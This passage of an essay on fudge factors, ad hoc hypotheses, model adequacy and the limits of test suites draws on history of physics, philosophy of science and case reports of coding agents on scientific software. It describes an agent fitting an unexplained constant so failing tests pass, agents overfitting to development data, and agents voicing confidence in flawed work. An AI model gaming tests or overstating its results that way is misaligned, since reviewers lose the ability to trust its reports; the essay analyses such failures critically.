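Here P(k) is the power spectrum from the simplest version of the theory and c² is a free parameter. Cosmologists often fit c² to the survey they are analysing, so the correction can fail the test of independence. But the theory requires the term and determines its shape. The k² factor makes the correction fade on the largest scales, where the small-scale physics shouldn't matter.

α seemed to belong in the same company. According to Nguyen, the agent treated it as a free parameter inside an existing physics formula, and counterterms are free parameters too. The difference is that the theory leaves the size of a counterterm open, while the coefficient that α multiplied already had a value, which was 1. Fitting c² fills in a blank. Fitting α overwrote an answer.

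Numerical stabilisers fail a different test, which is whether the term represents something real. A shock wave from an explosion is far thinner than the grid cells used to simulate it, and a program that doesn't allow for this produces wild oscillations around the shock. In 1950 John von Neumann and Robert Richtmyer solved this by adding an artificial friction that spreads the shock over a few cells. No real fluid has this friction, but it shrinks towards zero as the cells get smaller, so anyone can rerun the program on a finer grid and check that the answer doesn't depend on it. If an engineer instead adjusted the friction on one grid until the simulated blast matched a measurement, it would become a fudge factor, even though the equations were the same.

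A declared discrepancy term is a statistical correction, labeled as such, for what a model leaves out. It doesn't need a physical meaning either, as long as nobody presents it as physics.

Passing a single question can also mislead. Somebody could calculate the pendulum constant 1.031 from the theory at 40 degrees, without looking at any test results, and it would still be wrong at 90. In the toy formula for the damping, e^(−x) × (1 + αx), setting x to zero gives 1 for every α, so that limiting case can't reveal a wrong α. A reviewer has to choose a limit in which the suspect number affects the result, such as the one without any growth of structure, where α has to be 1.

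### A formula, a constant and two planets

In October 1900 the German physicist Max Planck presented a formula that he could not derive. It concerned the light that a hot body gives off. The best earlier formula, due to Wilhelm Wien, made the intensity at frequency ν proportional to ν³ ÷ e^y, where y is the frequency divided by the temperature, times a constant. New measurements in Berlin showed that this was too low at low frequencies. Planck's version was:

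ν³ ÷ (e^y − 1)

The only change to Wien's formula is the subtracted 1. When y is 5, it alters the result by less than 1%, so Wien's formula is still accurate. When y is 1, Wien's formula is 37% too low. When y is very small, e^y − 1 is almost equal to y, and the intensity becomes proportional to the temperature, as the experimenters had found.

Planck had interpolated between two known limits, and in October nobody could say what the 1 represented, but he hadn't been free to tune it. If it were 0.9, the denominator would approach 0.1 instead of zero as y shrinks, and the intensity would stop growing in proportion to the temperature. The same formula worked at every frequency and temperature that anyone had measured, which made it an empirical law awaiting an explanation rather than a constant that works at one setting.

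Planck took eight weeks to find an explanation. In December, he derived the formula by assuming that the body exchanges energy in portions of a fixed size, proportional to the frequency. He then used the constants in the formula to calculate the electron's charge to within about 3% of the modern value, when direct measurements were much further off. Light from a furnace had no obvious connection with the electron's charge, so this was a severe test of constants fitted to that light.

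Albert Einstein added the cosmological constant, Λ, to his equations of gravity in 1917 because he believed that the universe was static, and without Λ it would collapse. He set its value so that its repulsion exactly balanced the pull of matter. But the universe is expanding, and the balance was also unstable, because a slight expansion would have weakened gravity and led to more expansion. Einstein abandoned Λ in 1931. In 1998 two teams found that distant exploding stars were fainter than expected, which meant that the expansion was speeding up, and cosmologists restored Λ with a new value.

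Λ still fails the question about independence, because its value is known only from cosmological data. Naive estimates from quantum theory are too large by as much as 120 orders of magnitude, and physicists also dispute what Λ represents. But Einstein's theory has a natural place for exactly one such term and requires it to be the same everywhere and at all times, so observations could contradict it. In 2025 the DESI galaxy survey reported hints, short of a firm detection, that the repulsion is weakening, which a true constant cannot do. The 1917 value was a fudge factor or very close to one, but the modern value, though it has the same symbol and appears in the same equation, is better described as a measured constant without an explanation.

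The cases of Uranus and Mercury show that a correction can be wrong without being a fudge. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its calculated path, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed from its calculated path. Its closest point to the Sun was advancing by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen body or group of bodies, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet they called Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein's theory accounted for the 43 arcseconds in 1915, with no parameter to adjust.

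Before anyone had searched for them with a telescope, Neptune and Vulcan had much the same standing as hypotheses. Le Verrier had fitted each planet's properties to the anomaly it was meant to explain, but each was an identifiable object, and the law of gravity determined its other effects. Adding a planet was also the sensible first move. Smith points out in *Closing the Loop* that by 1887 no scientific theory had passed more extensive or more stringent tests than Newton's theory of gravity.

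The real fudge in this story is a less famous proposal by the American astronomer Asaph Hall, who suggested in 1894 that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. With a power of 2 + δ, the closest point of a nearly circular orbit advances by about πδ radians per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the missing 43 arcseconds require δ = 0.00000016. The Moon completes about 1,337 orbits in a century, so the same δ would shift its closest point by 43 × 1,337 ÷ 415 = 139 arcseconds. Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion, published in 1903, ruled out a shift of that size.

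### Ad hoc hypotheses

Philosophers call an addition made to save a theory from contrary evidence an ad hoc hypothesis. Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), accepted such additions only if they made the theory easier to refute. The Neptune hypothesis meets this requirement because it predicted where astronomers would see a new planet. Newton's vapours and α also meet it, although both are false. The vapours imply that sound is slower on dry days, and α implies definite errors at other growth rates. Popper's requirement excludes only additions that nobody could test, and a number in a computer program is almost always testable.

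Imre Lakatos's *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970) distinguishes three senses in which an addition to a theory can be ad hoc. In the first, it predicts nothing new, and in the second, none of its new predictions come true. By the second standard, the proposed planet Vulcan was ad hoc because it was never found, while Neptune was not. That standard is reasonable for judging a research programme over decades, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has to decide today whether to accept a code change. In the third sense, an addition is ad hoc if it doesn't fit the programme's guiding ideas, even when its predictions succeed.

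Samuel Schindler proposes a similar account in *A Coherentist Conception of Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (2018). On his account, a hypothesis introduced to save a theory is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it. Vulcan was not ad hoc, because astronomers knew the solar system contained planets and had recently found Neptune in the same way. The value α = 0.27 was ad hoc because nothing in perturbation theory supports it. Of the three accounts, this is the most useful for reviewing code, because a reviewer can apply it before any new data arrive.

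A reviewer should ask for a reason for the number in a correction term, as well as for the kind of thing it supposedly measures. Newton's contemporaries had good reasons to believe in particles and vapours, so his hypotheses pass if the reviewer asks only whether such things exist. But they had no reason to believe in one part of vapour to ten of air.

### Corrections that begin unexplained

But a rule against unexplained terms would have ruled out Biot's heating, Planck's 1 and the modern Λ, which all entered physics before anyone could explain or independently confirm them. It would also have ruled out much of what scientists now regard as their best work.

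The objection is correct about the rule, but scientists can still handle unexplained terms in different ways. The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler faced the same gap as Newton. In 1759 his best calculation of the speed of sound gave 894 feet per second, against a measured speed of almost 1,100, and he wrote that "no one has yet discovered the cause of this excess over theory". Euler's readers therefore knew that something was missing and roughly how big it was, while anyone who trusted Newton's 1,142 had no reason to look for a missing cause. Other physicists dismissed Newton's explanation, so the gap remained visible until Laplace could fill it.

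α was more dangerous in this respect. It removed the last two failures in the test results, and these were the only sign there that part of the program still ignored the angle. Had the agent left the two tests failing, or committed α with a note that it had no derivation and was valid only for the cosmology used in the fit, the next person to read the code would have known where to look.

Documenting a correction term isn't enough, since a wrong constant still gives wrong answers. Somebody also has to test the term on cases its author didn't use to tune it. Chemists later confirmed the heating Biot proposed by measuring it in a glass vessel, whereas Hall's exponent failed when applied to the Moon's motion.

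The point in the Moon's orbit closest to the Earth moves round about twice as fast as Newton's theory seemed to predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* describes this discrepancy as the most glaring of the theory's loose ends. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut openly proposed to the Paris Academy that a small extra term be added to the law of gravity. Others there attacked the proposal, and he kept working on the calculation. In 1749 he withdrew the term after finding that he had left out some of the smaller effects of the Sun's pull. Including them produced the missing half of the motion without any change to the law.

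## Predictive adequacy and explanatory correctness

Clairaut's extra term and his longer calculation both made the predicted orbit match the Moon's, so agreement with observation could not show which explanation was correct.

A model has predictive adequacy if its outputs are accurate enough over a stated range of conditions. It has explanatory correctness if its outputs are accurate because its parts represent what produces the phenomenon. Philosophers have developed stricter and looser versions of both standards.

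### Two standards for a model

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls a theory empirically adequate if all its claims about observable things and events are true. He includes events that nobody has observed or ever will observe, so no finite set of tests can establish empirical adequacy. The pendulum program with the constant 1.031 passes its twenty tests, but it isn't empirically adequate, because it mispredicts the visible motion of a pendulum released at 90 degrees.

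Few working models would meet this standard. Wendy Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2020) proposes a more practical one, adequacy for a purpose, which depends on what a model represents and on who will use it, how, and in what circumstances. A climate model can be good enough for estimating the planet's average warming but useless for forecasting rainfall in one valley. Predictive adequacy is the special case where the purpose is to predict certain quantities within a certain tolerance.

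James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) argues that an explanation lets people answer questions about what would have happened under changed conditions, in particular if someone had intervened to change one factor. The textbook formula correctly predicts that making a pendulum's rod four times as long doubles its period. The tuned program makes the same prediction, so it explains why long pendulums swing slowly. But it also falsely implies that pulling the weight further aside does not affect the period. A model can therefore explain one thing correctly and another incorrectly, so a reviewer has to specify the question before judging the explanation.

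### Neither property guarantees the other

Ptolemy's astronomy predicted well, but its explanation was wrong. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, notes that navigators relied on it until recently, long after astronomers had abandoned the theory behind it. In Ptolemy's system, Venus moves on a small circle whose centre, an empty point, travels around the Earth on a large circle. In reality, the line from the Earth to Venus is the line from the Earth to the Sun plus the line from the Sun to Venus. Ptolemy's large circle corresponds to the first line and his small circle to the second, and the circles' sizes affect the direction in which Venus appears only through their ratio. He fitted that ratio to observations and got 0.719, close to the actual ratio of Venus's distance from the Sun to the Earth's, which is 0.723.

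The reverse case is a correct explanation that gives accurate predictions only for a short time. One example is a pendulum hung from the weight of another, with both swinging widely. Newton's laws still give the right equations and explain every turn the weights make, but small errors grow very fast. If they grow tenfold every second, an error of a thousandth of a degree in the starting angle becomes ten degrees after four seconds. Measuring the starting angle ten times more precisely extends accurate prediction by one second.

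### A wrong model that predicts better

Shmueli, a statistician, makes a more surprising point, that a deliberately wrong model can predict better than the correct one. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise comes from the new observation itself, and no model can remove it. Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form, and variance comes from estimating its parameters from a limited sample. A modeller who wants to explain tries to minimise bias, while one who wants to predict can accept some bias if this reduces the error from variance by more than it adds.

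Suppose a student times a one-metre pendulum once at each of ten angles, 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 40 degrees, with a stopwatch error of about 0.1 seconds. At these angles the correct model is very nearly T = a + bθ², with a and b to be fitted. The wrong model ignores the angle and fits only T = a. Shmueli gives a general condition for when leaving something out improves the predictions, which in this case becomes:

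σ² > b² × S

σ is the stopwatch error, b is the true coefficient, about 0.125, and S measures how much θ² varies in the sample (the sum of its squared deviations from the average). The left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.0157 × 0.250 = 0.0039, so the student should ignore the angle. The table gives the typical error in the predicted period at those angles, excluding the noise in any new timing.

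| Number of timings | Correct model | Model without the angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 s | 0.037 s |
| 30 | 0.026 s | 0.027 s |
| 300 | 0.008 s | 0.021 s |

With ten timings, the estimate of b is so poor that including it makes the predictions worse. With three hundred, the correct model predicts much better, because more data reduce variance but not bias. Shmueli lists the conditions that favour the wrong model: noisy data, a small or narrow sample, a weak effect, or highly correlated predictors. Under those conditions, choosing a model by its predictive accuracy can mean choosing the less correct one.

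### The argument from success

Most people still feel that a model that keeps getting things right must be right. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the thought its best-known form in 1975, when he wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Applied to a single model, the argument runs:

1. The model's predictions succeed.
2. This success would be unlikely if the model were wrong.
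3. So the model is probably right.

The conclusion depends on the premises and also on how likely the model was to be right before anyone tested it. Suppose a correct program always passes a test suite and a wrong one passes one time in a thousand. If the program had an even chance of being right beforehand, a pass raises the odds to a thousand to one. But if only one of 10,000 candidates is right, about ten wrong ones will also pass, so a program that passes has only about a one in eleven chance of being right. In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004), P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender accuse both sides of the debate about realism of neglecting this prior probability. Much the same reasoning applies to a coding agent that tries thousands of variants and keeps the one that passes.

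The second premise has problems of its own. One is underdetermination, which means that the data fit several incompatible explanations equally well. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, illustrates it with Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed round yellow peas with wrinkled green ones, and in the second generation he got round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in the proportions 9:3:3:1. He explained this by hereditary factors, of which each parent passes on one per trait at random. McCormick's rival model contains no heredity. Each pea's shape and colour come from two weighted coin flips, with a 3/4 chance of round and a 3/4 chance of yellow:

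3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16

The match is exact, so counting more peas from the same cross will never separate the two models. Preferring the simpler model won't help either, since the coins are arguably simpler. The models differ when a first-generation hybrid is crossed with a wrinkled green plant. Mendel's rule then gives equal numbers of all four kinds, while the coins still give 9:3:3:1. Among 1,200 offspring, Mendel's rule predicts 300 wrinkled green peas and the coins predict 75.

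McCormick also trained small neural networks on simulated second-generation peas and tested their predictions for this other cross. Even networks that were almost equally accurate on second-generation peas gave noticeably different predictions. The spread fell from 0.095 to 0.029 in a second group of networks, which was trained on several labelled crosses. The drop is less impressive because that training data included examples of the cross being predicted, but it still shows that the first group lacked this kind of data.

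False theories have sometimes succeeded. In the nineteenth century, many doctors blamed cholera on miasma, or bad air from rotting matter. The statistician William Farr found that deaths in London's 1849 epidemic fell steadily with a district's height above the Thames, as the theory would predict if the river gave off bad air. McCormick adds that sanitary reforms based on the theory often improved health. But the low districts also had dirtier water. In 1854 the doctor John Snow compared the customers of two water companies whose pipes ran down many of the same streets. Houses supplied from the sewage-laden part of the river had 315 cholera deaths per 10,000, while those supplied by the other company had 37. Neighbours breathed the same air, so the air couldn't account for the difference.

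False theories can also make novel predictions that turn out to be correct, which weakens the defence that Farr had only described a pattern and that a novel prediction would be harder to get from a false theory. Augustin-Jean Fresnel believed that light was a wave in a material ether, which does not exist. In 1818 his critic Siméon Denis Poisson worked out that, if Fresnel was right, a bright spot should appear in the middle of the shadow of a small disc. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) collects many such theories, including the one that treated heat as a fluid, which Laplace used to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound.

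John Worrall answers in *Structural Realism* (1989) that Fresnel's theory was right about the structure of light, since its equations survived even though the ether didn't. This seems a good answer, but it gives up the original conclusion, because success now supports only the parts of a theory that produced it, and someone has to identify those parts. Most of the code that contained α = 0.27 was correct, and its agreement with the reference program was good evidence for that part of the code but no evidence for α.

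This is because the second premise fails completely for tuned numbers. A search for a constant that would make the twenty pendulums pass was bound to find one, so they would have been just as likely to pass whether or not the constant represented anything real.

### Predicting data and accommodating them

Philosophers say that a theory accommodates an observation if its author used the observation to build the theory, and predicts the observation otherwise. Most people give more credit for prediction. *State of the field*, a survey of the subject, considers a scientist who claims to have predicted results that she had only accommodated, and reports that this lie has been compared to fabricating data. Such a strong objection would be strange if the difference had no bearing on how well the results support the theory.

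*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) uses overfitting to explain why predicting data can support a theory more than being built to fit them, even though the theory and the data are the same either way. Overfitting means fitting the accidents of a data set along with the pattern in it. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through all ten of the student's pendulum timings, including their stopwatch errors, but it will then swerve wildly between them and fit the next ten timings badly. A successful prediction is therefore evidence that the theory's author did not overfit.

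Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when the methods behind it fail to guard against overfitting. One such guard is Akaike's criterion, which takes a model's fit (the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data) and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. If everyone can see that a scientist used such a guard properly, they learn little more about overfitting from a successful prediction. The scientist who accommodated all twenty timings may even have the better model, because it was fitted to more data.

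An old observation also supports a theory as strongly as a new one when the theory has nothing that could be adjusted to fit it. Einstein could not have tuned his equations to produce Mercury's anomalous precession of 43 arcseconds per century, so that observation counted in full as evidence for general relativity.

Overfitting doesn't explain what went wrong with the pendulum constant, though. The program had one adjustable number and twenty tests. If each reference value carried a random error of 1%, correcting a uniform error of 3% would improve the fit term in Akaike's score by 20 × 3² ÷ 2 = 90, while the penalty for the extra parameter would be only 1. Including the constant 1.031 would therefore greatly improve the score, and the program would also pass any number of new tests at 40 degrees. New data are a better test than old data only if they differ in a respect that matters, and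 methods for preventing overfitting don't check whether they do.

Peter Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2004) offers a reason that fits this case better. A scientist who already knows the answer has a motive to fudge the theory to fit it, which a scientist who doesn't know the answer can't do. The advantage of prediction therefore depends again on what the reviewer can see. The physicist who asked where α came from could check for fudging without a new measurement. When a reviewer can trace every number in a model to its source in this way, it matters much less whether the data came before or after the model.

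### Whether adequacy is enough

Instrumentalists regard theories as tools for calculating and see no need for the idea that a theory is true, so they would ask why the origin of a number should matter if the results are good. Van Fraassen, by contrast, thinks that theories make real claims about unobservable things, but that science aims only at empirical adequacy. On his view, a scientist who accepts a theory needs to believe only that it is empirically adequate. In reply to Putnam, he argues that current theories are successful because scientists discarded the unsuccessful ones, so their success is no miracle and can be explained without appeal to truth.

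This describes the search that produced 0.27 rather well. But selection explains only why the surviving model passed the tests used to select it. It gives no reason to expect the model to pass the next test, as anyone who accepts a theory as empirically adequate does. Van Fraassen's view also does not justify accepting α, which gives wrong results for observable galaxies at other growth rates. He and a realist would both reject it, and would disagree only about a model that was right about everything observable.

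The statistician Leo Breiman made a more practical argument in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which describes two cultures in his profession. By his estimate, 98% of statisticians assumed a form for the process behind their data, such as a linear equation, and drew conclusions from the fitted parameters. The other 2% treated the process as unknown and judged algorithms by their accuracy on new data. He objected that the majority's conclusions were about the model's mechanism rather than nature's.

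Breiman's main evidence was what he called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of thirty to predict an outcome. Many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest, but they disagree about which variables matter. Breiman once trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions that were about equally accurate. Because of this effect, Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, statisticians of the first culture can't determine which model generated their data.

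McCormick's pea example raises the same problem for anyone who infers a mechanism from a model's fit. McCormick concludes that scientists should state their assumptions and collect data that distinguish the candidate explanations, whereas Breiman concluded that they should aim for accuracy first and try to understand afterwards. Breiman listed information about nature as one of the two goals of statistics, but he was willing to give up a lot of clarity for accuracy. Even though he gave random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, an F for interpretability, he favored them for their accuracy. One cut the error on a letter-recognition task from 12.4% to 3.4%.

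One of Breiman's projects shows how strong the case for judging models by outcomes can be. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which of thousands of compounds contained chlorine, but had too few chemists to examine them all. Breiman had measurements of 30,000 compounds with known structures. He set 5,000 aside at random and built a decision tree from the rest. The tree classified 95% of the 5,000 correctly, with a standard error of only about 0.3 percentage points. If the agency's future compounds resemble those in the database, it can expect roughly 95% accuracy regardless of how the tree classifies them, and an explanation wouldn't make that estimate more certain.

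McCormick accepts that many scientific and policy tasks can do without a mechanism. The machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux goes further, arguing in a set of slides that conclusions from a model's parameters lose their rigour when the model's ingredients are wrong, and that science should reason more from models' outputs.

It is hard to know whether future cases will resemble the tested ones. Breiman says that the theory behind algorithmic models assumes only that the data are independent draws from the same distribution. Randomly splitting a database of compounds makes this true of the test set, but not of next year's compounds. When the test cases aren't drawn at random from actual use, someone has to decide which differences between cases matter. Twenty pendulums of different lengths look like a varied sample to someone who believes that only length affects the period. So judging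 a model by outcomes alone usually still relies on some causal knowledge.

### False models that explain

The opposite complaint is that explanatory correctness is too strict a standard. Physicists explain pendulums with equations that assume a weightless rod and a vacuum, though real pendulums have neither. Michael Strevens argues in *Depth* (2008) that a good idealisation leaves out, or falsifies, only what makes no difference to the thing being explained. An explanation of a pendulum's period can ignore the air, because the air hardly affects the period, but an explanation of why the pendulum eventually stops has to include air resistance.

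This is a reason to judge a model's parts by the question it has to answer, which Woodward's account already requires, but it doesn't justify the tuned constant. Adding missing physics improves an idealised model, but it makes a model worse if a fudge factor already compensates for what was missing. The textbook formula is an idealisation, and including the factor for the angle makes it exact. Including the same factor in the tuned program gives 1.031 × 1.031 = 1.063 at 40 degrees, where the true value is 1.031, so a program that was almost exactly right is now 3% off.

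### Understanding from opaque models

Nobody can run this test on a neural network with millions of weights, because nobody knows what to put back. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that opacity is not the main obstacle to explaining things with such models, though many people conclude that they can't explain anything because they are opaque.

Sullivan starts with a very simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. This shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, which philosophers call a "how-possibly" explanation. To learn whether preferences did segregate any actual city, researchers needed evidence about why people move, and only limited evidence arrived years later. Knowing more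 about the program would not have helped, since the model works equally well with coins or on a computer. Sullivan calls the lack of evidence connecting a model to the world "link uncertainty".

She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, called deep patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It was unexpectedly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes in routine check-ups, so the tests don't single out the people at risk. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions instead of the disease, and therefore gives less understanding.

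The third predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures of each person, it distinguished gay from straight men 91% of the time and gay from straight women 83% of the time. Its creators took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones. Since all three models are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that understanding varies with the evidence for the link.

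The comparison is good evidence that the link matters. It can't show that opacity doesn't matter, just as twenty pendulums all at 40 degrees can't show that the angle doesn't matter. Sullivan also argues that a climate scientist needn't know how a program computes factorials, as long as the results are right. But the scientist knows what a factorial is. A network that reads handwritten digits from a grid of 28 by 28 black or white pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, about 10²³⁶, and nobody can write down the correct answer for each or the rule that the network follows. People also sometimes get evidence about the link by examining how a network works. If they discover that it relies on grooming, they learn something about both the network and the link.

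Sullivan has since given opacity a larger role. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that when mistakes would have serious consequences, a model needs both more validation against the world and more transparency. She has kept the comparison with Schelling. *Do ML models represent their targets?* treats learned models as highly idealised toy models, which can succeed without resembling what they model.

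Other philosophers think this is the wrong comparison. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, liken learned models to phenomenological models, which describe a pattern in data without deriving it from a theory, and argue that people build learned models mostly without regard to the field's theories. Planck's formula of October 1900 was a phenomenological model. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, says that Sullivan therefore overstates how much such models explain. Schelling had a mechanism but no data to connect it to real cities. The deep patient network came from data, so it is connected to real patients, but nobody knows what causes the patterns it found, a problem Jensen calls "mechanism uncertainty".

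The two diagnoses lead to different research. Sullivan suggests that scientists could strengthen the link for deep patient with further statistical models, long-term studies or clinical trials. If Jensen is right, another statistical model that finds the same correlation in the same kind of records will add little, and a trial that changes one of the indicators and tracks the disease would add much more.

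## How a finite test suite can pass a wrong model

More tests of the same kind often add nothing, and a little algebra shows why. Let f be the correct function, and let h be any function that equals zero at every input in the test suite. A program that computes

f(x) + c × h(x)

passes every test, whatever the value of c.

Suppose a program should return the square of a number, and the suite tests it on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A program that returns x² + c × h(x) passes for any c if h(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5), because h is zero at all five inputs. At x = 6, h is 120, so with c = 1 the program returns 36 + 120 = 156, and a different c could produce any other answer. Adding 6 to the suite makes this program fail, but multiplying h by (x − 6) gives another wrong program that passes. If the tests allow a tolerance, wrong programs pass more easily, because c × h only has to be small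 at the tested inputs.

The argument applies to every finite test suite, including excellent ones, so it can't by itself show that a particular suite is inadequate. Nobody writes that polynomial by accident. The danger is an h simple enough to come from an ordinary mistake. The tuned pendulum program differs from the correct one by a term that is zero at 40 degrees for every length, so testing a thousand lengths at that angle would be no better than testing twenty.

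Suites that change one setting at a time are also open to a simple h. Suppose two parameters a and b have default values a₀ and b₀, and a program contains this error:

c × (a − a₀) × (b − b₀)

The error is zero whenever either parameter has its default value. Testing a program with ten parameters at its defaults and then changing each parameter alone takes eleven runs, none of which would reveal the error. Trying two values of every parameter in every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs. If the error is larger than the tolerance, a single run with all ten values chosen at random would usually reveal it.

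### What a series of passes proves

Random tests also allow a statement about how often a program fails. If it gives wrong answers on a fraction p of all inputs, the chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If 300 random tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a program that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

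The bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Even when the tests are a fair sample of actual use, they can leave out a rare condition. A condition that occurs in one of every 1,000 cases has a 74% chance of being absent from 300 random tests (0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.74), and the program could be wrong every time it occurs. The bound would still be correct, since the overall failure rate would be only 0.1%. But the bound doesn't reflect how serious each failure is, so missing a hurricane has the same effect on it as missing a shower.

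The bound also fails if the builder tuned the program against the tests. Suppose a coding agent writes 100 programs, each of which fails on its own random 12% of inputs. Each has about a 2% chance of passing 30 random tests (0.88³⁰ = 0.022), but the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is about 89%. If one passes, the agent submits it, and a reviewer who applies the bound wrongly concludes that it fails on less than 10% of inputs. A search guided by the size of the error, such as a grid search, needs far fewer attempts. Thirty tests that the agent has never run would make the bound valid again.

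Finally, n must be the number of independent tests. A program that simulates a galaxy survey can return hundreds of numbers from one run, all computed with the same physical parameters. With α = 0.27, the program matched the reference at hundreds of points, but all at one cosmology, so they count as a single test of how it responds to a change of cosmology. For n = 1, the exact formula gives p = 0.95, so a pass rules out only failure rates above 95%, and even that assumes nobody tuned the program to pass.

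### Four ways to miss an error

A suite can pass a wrong program for any of these reasons:

1. It never varies the condition on which the error depends.
2. Its tolerance is wider than the error's effect.
3. A second error cancels the first.
4. It checks a quantity that the error doesn't affect.

All four occur in recent work by coding agents. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects eight projects in which researchers used agents to repair, speed up or rewrite scientific software. OpenAI, which employs several of the authors, published the report in July 2026. The teams wrote up their own projects and the editors didn't reproduce every result, so the successes need more caution than the failures. According to OpenAI's post of the same title (2026), which announced the report, the agents often expressed confidence in work that contained clear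 errors.

One team asked an agent to speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes from long stretches of DNA. Some of the agent's early proposals reduced the number of times the program corrects errors in its input, or fixed the size of its data structures to suit the small data set used for development. The problems with such changes can go unnoticed until somebody runs the program on a larger genome. The version the team eventually accepted was 25% faster on simulated data that had not been used for development, but only 15% faster on real human DNA.

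The most instructive project is a rewrite of bayesm, a statistics package that marketing researchers use to estimate consumers' preferences. Agents running GPT-5.2 translated it into the programming language Rust, as bayesm-rs, and later added two extensions.

The package fits Bayesian models. Such a model combines a prior, which is a probability distribution for its unknown parameters, with data to get an updated distribution called the posterior. The posterior seldom has a usable formula, so a program called a sampler moves through the possible values at random and records thousands of draws.

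Two correct samplers never produce identical draws, so the team compared averages. For each parameter, they divided the gap between the old and new programs' means by the posterior's standard deviation and counted any result above 0.25 as a failure.

The basic rewrite passed, but it would also have passed with a real bias of a fifth of a standard deviation. In the main test, on a survey about digital cameras, the largest gap was 0.177 with 100,000 draws and 0.237 with 200,000. If the gap were only random noise, doubling the draws should have shrunk it by a factor of about 1.4. Each figure is the largest gap from a single comparison, so chance may still explain the increase, and the version that used eight processor threads had gaps below 0.05. Repeating the runs could show whether it was chance, but someone who sees only "pass" has no reason to repeat them.

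### An inverted scale that cancelled out

One extension added two new samplers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and a self-adjusting version called NUTS. Both need an estimate of how wide each parameter's posterior is, so they can take large steps for parameters with wide posteriors and small steps for those with narrow ones. The agents' code should have supplied the variance, which is the square of the width, but it supplied one divided by the variance.

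In the standard version, each parameter's step is proportional to a common step size ε times the parameter's width. With the scale inverted, the step is proportional to ε divided by the width. Suppose every parameter has a width of 3. The correct steps are then proportional to 3ε and the faulty ones to ε/3, so the faulty steps are one-ninth the correct size. But the sampler tunes ε automatically, so the faulty version makes ε nine times larger and then moves exactly as the correct one would.

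If one parameter has a width of 1 and another a width of 9, the correct steps are ε and 9ε, but the faulty ones are ε and ε/9. Relative to the narrow parameter, the wide one moves only 1/81 as far as it should, and no choice of ε can make both steps correct.

The first tests used simulated consumers whose preferences had four coefficients, then eight, and all the parameters had roughly the same width. The faulty samplers passed, with no gap above 0.095. On the eight-coefficient problem they even looked like an improvement, because they produced between 1.45 and 1.83 times as many effective draws per second as the old sampler. (Successive draws resemble each other, so statisticians count how many independent draws they are worth.)

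The error showed up in a different model. One of its parameters had a posterior about nine times wider than the others, and it barely moved during the run. NUTS produced the equivalent of only 224 independent draws for it, when the team required 400. The narrow parameters jumped from one side of the posterior to the other, so the standard formula gave HMC an effective sample size 3.6 times the number of draws it had made.

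The team then plotted the scale the sampler had learned for each parameter against that parameter's true variance, and every point lay on the curve 1/variance. When they switched off the learned scales, the sampler could take steps about 30 times larger and came close to working. Both checks involved an intermediate value inside the program. More comparisons of the final output on models with equal widths would have kept passing, because tuning ε would have kept cancelling the error.

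### Simulation-based calibration

NUTS also had a defect in how it built its path through the possible values. The defect biased a covariance parameter, which describes how consumers' preferences vary together. The team had compared population means, and those agreed.

They found the bias with simulation-based calibration, a procedure by Talts and colleagues that tests a sampler without a reference program:

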